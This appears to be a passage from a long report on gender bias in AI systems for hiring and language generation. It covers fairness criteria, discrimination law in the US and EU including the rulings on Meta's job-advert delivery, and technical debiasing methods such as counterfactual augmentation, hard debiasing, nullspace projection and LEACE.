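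If those 770 surgeons were the only candidates for the next selection, the same rates would reduce the share of women to 9 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds, letting the gap widen as the share of women fell, and the imbalance kept growing. The simulation shows how repeated selection can compound an imbalance, but it does not predict what would happen in a real profession, which gains new members every year.

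### Separate thresholds

Many classifiers give each person a score and select everyone above a threshold. Hardt and colleagues show that a developer can achieve equal opportunity by setting a separate threshold for each group, without retraining the classifier.

Suppose the threshold for surgeons is 0.5, and 80 percent of the female surgeons score above 0.4. Lowering the threshold for women to 0.4 raises the number of women found from 90 to 120. Together with the 680 men, that makes 800 surgeons, of whom 15 percent are women, the same share as at the start.

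The lower threshold also selects more women who are not surgeons. If 20 of them score above 0.5 and 50 score above 0.4, precision for women falls from 82 percent (90 of 110) to 71 percent (120 of 170). Hardt and colleagues consider it fair for the employer to bear this burden instead of the women the classifier misses, because the employer can reduce it by building a better classifier.

Raising the threshold for men would also restore the 15 percent. If the classifier recognised only 60 percent of the men, it would find 510 men and 90 women. This would satisfy equal opportunity, but the classifier would miss 170 more male surgeons and find no additional women. An employer therefore has to specify an acceptable true positive rate as well as require equal rates.

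One threshold per group may not be enough to achieve equalized odds. Moving a group's threshold changes its true and false positive rates together, so the employer can't set them independently. Hardt and colleagues propose using two thresholds for a group, accepting everyone above the higher one and accepting people between the two at random with a fixed probability. An employer may find it hard to explain to a rejected applicant that the decision was made by chance.

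More elaborate methods alter the training data or the training process. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared several of them with threshold adjustment by training 11,000 models on six data sets, mostly from an American census survey. At every level of inequality in error rates, adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat all the other methods. They argue that earlier comparisons were often misleading because the competing methods started from different models or left different amounts of inequality.

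This is good evidence for trying separate thresholds first when a system sorts people by data such as age, education and income. Cruz and Hardt compared racial groups and did not test text or images, so the result may not hold for classifiers of biographies. Separate thresholds also require data on each person's gender, so the system cannot ignore gender. In hiring, the law may forbid separate thresholds.

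### Questions that call for different answers

Several of these criteria equalise a rate between men and women, which is the wrong goal for some questions put to language models. The military draft in the United States, for example, applies to men but not to women, so a model that treats the two alike on this point is mistaken.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) define difference awareness as a model's ability to treat groups differently where a real difference calls for it. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 favour treating all groups alike.

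Wang and colleagues divide fairness tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests concern facts, such as whether women hold a disproportionate share of the jobs in an occupation. Normative tests concern what ought to happen, such as whether employers should try harder to recruit from a certain group, so their answers depend on values. Correlation tests, such as completing "The woman worked as", leave open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Wang and colleagues wrote no tests of this kind, because the right answer depends on which of the two is used as the baseline.

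They built four descriptive and four normative tests with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Half of the questions call for a distinction between two groups, and half call for treating them alike. Two scores summarise the answers:

DiffAware = correct distinctions / all questions that call for a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none is called for)

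Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 questions that do not. Its DiffAware is 0.6 and its CtxtAware is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that treats everyone alike gets a DiffAware of 0. Users need both scores because a model that always distinguishes can get a perfect DiffAware, even though its CtxtAware cannot exceed 0.5.

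Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

Wang and colleagues tested three of the larger models with four different instructions to avoid bias, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case. Models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither gender was. Instructions that encouraged distinctions raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, meaning that the models also made more distinctions where none was called for.

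The results on descriptive questions are the most convincing, because those questions have factual answers. A person who opposes affirmative action would disagree with some of the answers scored as correct on the normative tests. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the tests that fit their purposes rather than average across them. The scores also combine gender with race, religion and other characteristics, so a low score does not necessarily mean a model handles gender badly.

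Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) argue instead, in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. To test this, they had each model first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, then answer the question in light of that decision. They did this with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four normative tests. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test.

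They also searched seven open models for neurons linked to equal treatment and neurons linked to distinctions. Switching off either set lowered performance on the matching kind of question. When the models answered normally, the equal-treatment neurons were more active in over 70 percent of situations for six of the seven models. This supports the idea that equal treatment is the default.

The evidence that models can identify when to depart from that default is weaker. DiffAware counts only the questions that call for a distinction, so a model can raise its score by classifying nearly every question as one where group membership matters. In the first step, Llama 3 classified at least 98.9 percent of the questions in every test this way, when the correct figure was 50 percent. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the correct classification for the first step, the final answers hardly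 improved on two of the four tests. They left out the descriptive tests, so they haven't tested their explanation on the factual errors about women's jobs.

### Matching the criterion to the harm

The choice of criterion depends on what the system does and whom it could harm. For decisions about people, equal opportunity is usually the best starting point if there is a reliable record of who is qualified. It allows a perfectly accurate system, and it protects the people with the strongest complaint, who are those qualified but not selected. Hardt and colleagues warn that meeting a criterion does not prove that a system is fair, and bias that the criterion does not measure may remain. The table suggests a starting criterion for common uses.

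| Use | Harm to prevent | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions about men and women | A false answer, whether it exaggerates a difference or denies one | Accuracy, with DiffAware and CtxtAware as checks |
| Writing stories or making pictures of unnamed workers | A distorted picture of who does the job | A share of women that matches a stated baseline |
| Showing job advertisements | Women or men never hear about a job | Equal opportunity among interested people, or demographic parity if nobody can measure interest fairly |
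| Finding or shortlisting candidates | Qualified people of one gender go unnoticed | Equal opportunity |
| Flagging applications as fraudulent | Honest people of one gender fall under suspicion more often | Equal false positive rates, or equalized odds if missed fraud matters too |
| Giving recruiters a score to interpret | The same score means less for one gender | Calibration |
| Advising on pay | A lower figure for the same qualifications | The same advice whichever gender the user states, or counterfactual fairness if past discrimination affected the user's record |
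| Choosing people for training | People whom earlier discrimination held back miss out again | Counterfactual fairness, or demographic parity if nobody can defend a causal model |

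## What discrimination law requires and forbids

An employer who has chosen a fairness criterion must still meet it lawfully. Two legal ideas matter most. The first is treating someone worse because of sex, known as disparate treatment in American law and direct discrimination in EU law. The second is applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one sex without good enough justification, known as disparate impact in American law and indirect discrimination in EU law.

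### Two kinds of discrimination

A screening program that takes points off for the word "female" directly treats women worse. A program that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment applies the same rule to everyone, but it will probably reject more women than men, so the employer may have to justify it. The employer is responsible when recruitment software discriminates, as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, explains in *Recruiter or computer?* (2021).

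The concept of indirect discrimination began in the United States. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employment practice that shuts out Black applicants is unlawful, whatever the employer intended, unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) notes that this rule influenced the European one. Intent matters little for most AI systems, since indirect discrimination is probably more often accidental than intentional, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*.

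Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main American law on discrimination at work, now sets out the test in steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Under the EU's Directive 2006/54/EC, the test is instead whether the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the directive's definitions resemble those in the EU's other equality directives.

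Whether a court classifies a case as direct or indirect discrimination can decide the outcome. An employer may offer any good justification for indirect discrimination, while direct discrimination is usually lawful only under a short list of exceptions. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) discusses this difference.

A statistic's accuracy is a poor defence to a claim of direct discrimination. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city department required women to pay larger pension contributions than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but still found disparate treatment, because the law protects individuals and many women don't outlive the average man. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice similarly struck down an exemption that let insurers base prices on sex where statistics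 supported it. An employer whose software offered women lower salaries because women earn less on average would also be relying on a group average.

### When the correction uses gender

The classifier recognised 80 percent of the male surgeons and 60 percent of the female ones. If a hospital uses it to shortlist candidates who are all surgeons, women pass at 0.75 times the men's rate. American federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact, so leaving the system uncorrected exposes the hospital to a claim from the women.

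Lowering the threshold for women from 0.5 to 0.4 closed the gap. But a man who scores 0.45 can show that the hospital would have shortlisted him if he were a woman, which is disparate treatment on its face. Title VII also specifically forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of sex. A court might not regard every CV score as such a test, but the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply.

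EU law is slightly more permissive. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider reasons specific to the individual man. A fixed lower threshold for women applies regardless of such reasons and may also admit women with weaker qualifications, so it is hard to defend under either ruling.

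The safer course is to use gender when testing the system and leave it out when judging applicants. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. But the Court said an employer may consider fairness to every group while designing a test. An employer choosing between two equally accurate programs could therefore pick the one with the smaller gender gap, and every applicant would face the same standard. If no such program exists, the conflict remains, and the employer must show that the program it uses is necessary.

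### How an advert finds its audience

Job advertising raises these questions before anyone has applied. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, a budget and a goal, such as clicks. Each time the platform can show a user an advert, it holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. The highest bid doesn't always win, because the platform also weighs how likely the user is to respond, which it predicts from responses to earlier adverts.

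Suppose a garage advertises a job for a mechanic and bids one euro per click, in a simplified auction with invented figures. The platform predicts that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click, so showing the advert is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If a rival advert is worth 1.5 cents for everyone, the garage wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. In an audience with equal numbers of each, women would be a third of the people who clicked if everyone saw the advert, but no women see it. The platform also gets no new data on women's clicks that might correct its prediction.

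In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) measured how unevenly Facebook delivered job adverts to men and women. They advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and targeted the same audience at the same time with the same budget. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90 percent men, and those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent women. All the adverts faced the same competition from other advertisers, so competition can't explain the difference.

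Users' reactions to the adverts don't seem to explain it either. In another experiment, Ali and colleagues made the pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a white square but a program could still read the image. They aimed these adverts at all American users. Men made up about 58 percent of the audience for adverts with stereotypically masculine pictures and about 44 percent for those with stereotypically feminine ones. The platform must have classified the pictures automatically and chosen the audience accordingly.

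Part of the skew came from the advertiser's budget rather than from stereotypes. The same advert reached an audience that was more than 55 percent men on a very low budget and less than 45 percent men on a high one. Ali and colleagues attribute this to stronger competition for some users, which makes advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions to reach them. An employer could therefore reach fewer women just by spending less.

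### Separating skew from qualifications

American law lets advertisers select people by qualifications, and a platform could argue that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks. The 2019 results therefore did not establish unlawful discrimination. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed this objection by advertising pairs of jobs that need the same qualifications but are at companies with different workforces.

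| Job | Company with more men | Company with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% men) | Instacart (over 50% women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% women among all staff) | Netflix (35% women in technical jobs) |
| Sales associate | A car dealer (17.9% women across the trade) | A jeweller (62% women across the trade) |

If a platform considers only qualifications, both adverts in a pair should reach the same share of women. To see whether a difference could be chance, Imana and colleagues calculated

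*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women who saw each advert, *s* is the share for both together, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of views. A *Z* above 1.96 counts as significant. In one LinkedIn run, women were 232 of the 426 viewers of known gender for Instacart (54.5 percent) and 233 of the 474 for Domino's (49.2 percent). That gives a *Z* of about 1.6, so the five-point difference may be chance.

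On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant skew that matched the companies' workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine did, and that skew was barely significant and ran opposite to the workforces'. If LinkedIn had no skew, nine independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 37 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). However, the LinkedIn samples were small enough to miss a skew of a few points, so the results support a smaller skew than Facebook's more strongly than they support no skew at all.

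Imana and colleagues also tested whether the advertiser was responsible for the skew because it chose a goal that rewards clicks and applications. They repeated the Facebook adverts with the goal of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed a significant skew. The advertiser's choice therefore contributed, but the platform's own program skewed delivery even without it.

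It is less clear who is liable under American law. Imana and colleagues note that Title VII may not cover advertising platforms, and that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for content that others post, might shield them. That protection is weaker if the platform's own program caused the skew.

### The European decisions on Meta

On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta, which owns Facebook, had indirectly discriminated against Dutch users on the basis of gender. The campaign group Global Witness had supplied the evidence. It paid Facebook to show real vacancies from the job site Indeed with gender-neutral pictures and wording, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination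 in its advertising model* reports that, across several countries, men received 90.9 percent of the views of adverts for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women received 78.6 percent for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher.

According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute reasoned that showing job adverts is a service, so equality law applies to it. The Institute found that the test results created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta had to rebut and did not. It also found that Meta had a duty to monitor its program for stereotyping and to neutralise any it found.

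Global Witness, like Ali and colleagues, compared different jobs, so its figures alone don't rule out differences in interest or qualifications. The law didn't require them to, because once the figures had created a presumption of discrimination, Meta had to supply the explanation, and it has the data to do so. Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the program's inputs but did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping.

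France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached the same conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that the system treats users "differently because of their gender" and that this is indirect discrimination, as quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. But treating users differently because of their gender sounds more like direct discrimination. If the system uses gender as an input and this changes who sees an advert, a future complainant could argue that the stricter rule on direct discrimination applies, which would leave Meta far fewer possible justifications.

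Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would. The French watchdog recommended changes, and Meta had three months to propose some (Kumararajah, *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*). Meta rejected the ruling in November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). A court hearing a later claim can still draw on the reasoning in both decisions.

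Meta has defended itself by saying that it doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender. That is not enough, because the audits found a skew even though the researchers' own targeting was neutral. But to correct the skew, Meta has to know or estimate users' gender, so the remedy uses the characteristic that the law protects. The Dutch Institute had already faced a similar question over race. In 2023 it decided that the dating app Breeze had to prevent its matching program from disadvantaging dark-skinned users (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*).

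### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Its Annex III classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, including those meant to place targeted job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The provider of such a system must check its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. It is debatable whether a general advertising program like Facebook's counts as a recruitment system, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

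These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030. The equality directives still apply in the meantime, so the delay does not make a discriminatory hiring system lawful.

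The same regulation widened the permission to use sensitive personal data for detecting and correcting bias. The permission used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, and now also covers other providers and organisations that use AI systems. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. Whoever uses the sensitive data must let nobody else access it and must delete it once the bias is corrected. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses that the new permission creates no duty to look for bias.

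An employer doesn't need this permission to use data on gender alone. EU data protection law lists race, health and sexual orientation among the sensitive categories, but not sex, so the ordinary rules on personal data apply. The permission matters when an employer wants to know whether a system treats Black women differently from white women.

The AI Act also helps equality bodies get evidence. They can ask the national authorities supervising the Act for documents it requires, and those authorities can demand them from the company. By contrast, the Dutch Institute had to rely on a campaign group's test adverts.

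### American policy since 2025

In the United States, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rule on disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, directs agencies to give such cases low priority. The order's stated reason is that this liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. That fear is reasonable where an employer's only remedy is to set separate thresholds for different groups, but much less so where the employer could drop a requirement unrelated to the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025.

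An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under Title VII themselves. They may also be able to sue the company that sells the screening software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a rejected applicant to pursue disparate-impact claims over race, age and disability against the vendor.

Some states and cities have their own rules. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely on automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year and to publish the results. The audit reports each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, and a ratio calculated across all jobs can hide gaps that run in opposite directions in different jobs, as described earlier.

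Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating in hiring, and has required them to tell applicants when they use it. California's rules, in effect since October 1, 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. Under these rules, evidence that an employer did or did not test for bias is relevant in a discrimination case.

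### Portrayals

Nearly all of this law concerns decisions about people. A model that makes every nurse in its stories a woman does not deny anyone a job, so Title VII does not apply, and a story generator is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. The EU's directive on equal treatment in goods and services, 2004/113/EC, excludes the content of media and advertising. The complaint against Meta succeeded because it was about who saw the adverts rather than what they showed. One exception is the AI Act's ban on systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, which has applied since December 2, 2026, but it does not concern occupations.

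Title VII binds employers, employment agencies and unions, and a chatbot that suggests a lower salary to a woman than to a man is usually none of these. In Europe, the woman could argue, by analogy with the Dutch reasoning on job adverts, that the chatbot is a service that treats her worse because of her sex.

Employment law can also apply to a portrayal, depending on how it is used. Title VII forbids job notices that express a preference for one sex, unless sex is a genuine requirement of the job. An employer who publishes a model-written job advert that calls the future engineer "he" throughout may therefore face a claim, even though the same pronoun would be lawful in a story.

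## Changing the data or the model

A developer can correct a gender association at any stage of building a system, starting with the training text. People can read the text and see what a correction changes, which is much harder with a model's internal numbers. But correcting the text is expensive for a large language model, because the developer then has to retrain the model or at least train it further.

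### Swapping, rebalancing and rewriting

Counterfactual data augmentation copies every sentence that contains a gendered word and swaps the gender in the copy. For example, it copies "The nurse said that she was tired" as "The nurse said that he was tired". In the earlier invented example, ninety sentences about a nurse continued with "she" and ten with "he". The copies bring both counts to 100, so the best probability for "she" falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A variant, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the words in part of the text instead of adding copies, so the text doesn't double in length.

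A program that swaps gendered words can make a true sentence false. "In 1903 she became the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" becomes "In 1903 he became the first man to win a Nobel Prize", which is false because men had been winning since 1901. "She gave birth to twins" has the same problem. A developer can exclude sentences about history, medicine and named people from the swapping, but has to identify those sentences first.

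Rebalancing avoids such falsehoods because it uses only real sentences. To get an equal split, the developer could drop eighty of the ninety "she" sentences, or use each "he" sentence nine times. The developer could also match any other baseline. For example, keeping 69 "she" sentences and all ten "he" sentences would match the 87.3 percent of American nurses who are women. But repeating sentences also repeats everything else in them. If five of the ten "he" sentences mention how rare male nurses are, using each nine times would put 45 such mentions in the training data.

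Neutral rewriting replaces gendered words with neutral ones. Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, used a program that changes "he" and "she" to "they" and replaces 91 gendered nouns. In one Wikipedia sentence, "fireman" became "firefighter" and "his parents" became "their parents". They trained one set of word2vec vectors on about 250 million words of the original text and another on the rewritten version.

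The new vectors scored at most 0.01 lower than the old ones on two tests of word similarity, but the rewriting had only a modest effect on stereotypes. In a Word Embedding Association Test of male and female professions, the raw difference between the two lists fell from 0.97 to 0.76, while the effect size *d* fell only from 1.49 to 1.48. The effect size rose in two of the five gender tests. The rewritten text also contained no "he" or "she", so neither word had a vector. A language model trained only on such text would have no examples of how to refer to a man or a woman who uses those pronouns. Bartl and Leavy suggest rewriting only some of the pronouns, or only those that refer to people in general.

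Swapping pronouns does not remove links between words that are used mostly for the same gender. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) gives the example "he is a handsome engineer". Adding a copy with "she" balances the pronouns, but "handsome" still occurs next to "engineer" more often than "sentimental" does, because writers use both "handsome" and "engineer" mostly for men.

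George and colleagues correct the word counts before the vectors are learned. Suppose that writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones, and that two thirds of the engineers in the text are men. With equal numbers of each, "handsome" would occur with "engineer" 6/7 as often:

(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) / (⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1) = 2 / (7/3) = 6/7

The method reduced some of these indirect stereotypes but also slightly lowered the quality of the vectors. It needs a count of how often each pair of words appears together, so it suits GloVe better than a chat model.

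### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who published the homemaker analogy, also proposed hard debiasing, the best-known way to correct word vectors after training. The method has three steps and uses vectors of length 1.

1. Find the gender direction *g* from pairs such as "woman" and "man", and scale it to length 1.
2. Neutralise every word *w* that should have no gender. Subtract its component along *g*, then rescale the result to length 1:

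   *w*′ = (*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*) / ‖*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*‖

3. Equalise gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that they differ only in gender. If *μ* is the average of the two vectors and *ν* = *μ* − (*μ* · *g*)*g*, the new vectors are

   *ν* − √(1 − ‖*ν*‖²) *g* and *ν* + √(1 − ‖*ν*‖²) *g*.

This example uses invented vectors of two numbers. With *g* = (1, 0), the first number is the gender score, and positive means male. The vectors are (−0.6, 0.8) for "babysit", (−0.8, 0.6) for "grandmother" and (0.6, 0.8) for "grandfather". At the start, "babysit" has a cosine of 0.96 with "grandmother" and 0.28 with "grandfather".

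Neutralising "babysit" means subtracting −0.6 × (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after rescaling. Its cosines with "grandmother" (0.6) and "grandfather" (0.8) are still unequal, which equalising corrects. The average of the pair is (−0.1, 0.7), *ν* is (0, 0.7), and the new vectors are about (−0.71, 0.7) and (0.71, 0.7). Both have a cosine of 0.7 with "babysit".

Someone has to decide which words should be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449, and treated the rest of the 3 million words as neutral. They admit the choice is partly subjective. The word "nursing", for example, has one vector for both the profession, which has no gender, and nursing a baby, which does.

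After hard debiasing, crowdworkers saw a stereotype in 6 percent of the top 150 analogies, down from 19 percent. The pair "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer" remained, and three standard tests of vector quality gave nearly the same scores as before. However, equalising erases some real differences in meaning. For example, "grandfather" has a legal sense, as in "to grandfather a regulation", that "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried a softer version that keeps more of these differences, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

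### Stereotyped words still sit together

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that hard debiasing mostly hides the bias. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by their original scores, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A program then sorted the words' vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender with 99.9 percent accuracy before debiasing and 92.5 percent afterwards.

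They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to tell those that had leaned male before debiasing from those that had leaned female, and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right for 98.25 percent of them with the original vectors and 88.88 percent with the debiased ones, where guessing would get 50 percent. A different method, which trains GloVe to keep gender in one number that users can then delete, did worse on this test, because the classifier still got 96.53 percent right.

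Removing the gender direction, *g*, from word vectors hardly changes how close most words are to one another. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.5, and each has a cosine of −0.2 with *g*. Removing *g* from both changes the cosine between them to (0.5 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04), or about 0.48. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". A program that ranks CVs could learn to prefer one such cluster of words over another without ever using a gendered word.

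Some of this clustering reflects what words mean rather than bias. The most female words on Gonen and Goldberg's list include "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any useful set of vectors would put near related words. George and colleagues similarly object that nobody knows how far apart stereotyped words ought to be, since a word's ordinary meaning partly predicts its stereotype. So the 92.5 percent figure doesn't measure how much harmful bias remains, but it does show that the vectors still contain gender information, which is what matters for a CV classifier. In Bartl and Leavy's vectors, hard debiasing even raised the match between clusters and gender from 66 to 93 percent, while neutral rewriting lowered it slightly, to 64 percent.

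### Erasing everything a linear classifier can use

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents iterative nullspace projection, a method that learns from the data which directions in the vectors encode gender. It trains a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to predict gender. It then removes the direction the classifier used and trains a new one on what is left, repeating these steps until no linear classifier predicts gender better than guessing.

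After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male words from female ones fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. Removing just ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4 percent, while removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he" left it at 80.7 percent. But a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in a vector in more complicated ways, still identified the gender of 85.0 percent of the words after all 35 rounds.

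Repeated rounds of projection may not be necessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that one well-chosen projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds do, and changes the other words' vectors less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one can be enough. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If men and women have the same average vector, every linear classifier gives both groups the same average score, and the paper proves that none can predict gender better than a constant guess. The converse also holds, so preventing linear classifiers from predicting gender requires equal averages. LEACE calculates the smallest change to the vectors that makes the averages equal.

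The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to calculate the change. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. Changing the vectors this way also doesn't guarantee equal opportunity. Both papers tested their methods on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, using vectors from the language model BERT. The gap in the table is a kind of average, across all professions, of the difference between men's and women's true positive rates.

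| Vectors | Accuracy at naming the profession | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues: original | 80.9% | 0.184 |
| After iterative projection | 75.2% | 0.095 |
| *LEACE*: original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, with the profession classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier to the altered vectors undid about two thirds of LEACE's improvement. A developer who erases gender and then trains a hiring model on the result would be in the same situation.

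*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Suppose 80 percent of the men in a data set are surgeons and 20 percent are nurses, and the reverse is true of the women. A useful score might average 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, whatever their gender. Men would then average 0.8 and women 0.2, so gender can be predicted from the score and LEACE has to change it. One way to equalise the averages is to add 0.6 to every woman's score. Both groups now average 0.8, but female surgeons average 1.6 and male surgeons 1, so the score can be used to tell women from men among surgeons.

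He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If gender and profession are linked, any change that hides gender from linear classifiers both in the whole group and within each profession also destroys the linear information about profession. They propose equalising the averages for men and women within each profession instead. They tested the method on celebrity photographs and chest X-rays. On the X-rays, they used it to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it hid the tube about as well as LEACE did, and it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost.

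For a recruiter this is usually the better choice, since equal opportunity compares men and women in the same profession. It doesn't remove what can be inferred about gender from the profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had already trained each of their gender classifiers on one randomly chosen profession, which may be why their gap stayed small, though their method lowered accuracy by nearly six points.

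### Edits inside a language model

A language model produces a new list of numbers for each word at every layer. A developer can edit those lists while the model runs or switch off some of the parts that produce them. Many attempts to reduce gender bias this way focus on the last layers. According to a review in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), researchers have located gender bias mainly in the last four layers of GPT-2 and the last layer of BERT, both old and small models. They found it in components called attention heads, which bring in information from other words.

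Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied how models represent a user's expertise rather than gender. They gave three open models sentences typical of experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and sentences typical of beginners. In a middle layer of each model, they took the difference between the average internal numbers for the two sets as an expertise direction.

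They then added a multiple of this direction to the models' internal numbers, or subtracted it, without retraining. Adding it made answers to work questions harder to read, and subtracting it made them simpler. These changes also affected decisions about 111 CVs for an IT job. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, normally accepted 49.6 percent of the applicants, compared with 74.6 percent when the direction was added and 24.8 percent when it was subtracted. For Llama 3 8B, subtraction cut the acceptance rate from 95.3 to 41.2 percent.

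So the direction affects hiring decisions, but Fuentes and Mueller acknowledge that they did not remove a bias with it. Their edit raised or lowered the chances of all applicants. The direction also may not mean quite the same thing in every task, because the applicants that Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

The evidence on gender is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Overall, men and women did not differ significantly in hiring rates or in expertise scores, whether for the work questions or the CVs. Differences appeared in some occupations, but their direction varied by model. Income and education had clearer effects.

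Fuentes and Mueller chose the strength of the edit by weighing its effect on reading level against perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A stronger edit would have made the writing less natural. They did not test whether the edit made the models worse at other tasks, which an employer would need to know before using it.

### Whether the correction lasts

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further for one task. Correcting the pretrained model once for everybody would save a lot of work. An early study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), reported that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning could leave it less biased afterward, even with no further precautions during fine-tuning. The tasks it tested included predicting occupations from biographies.

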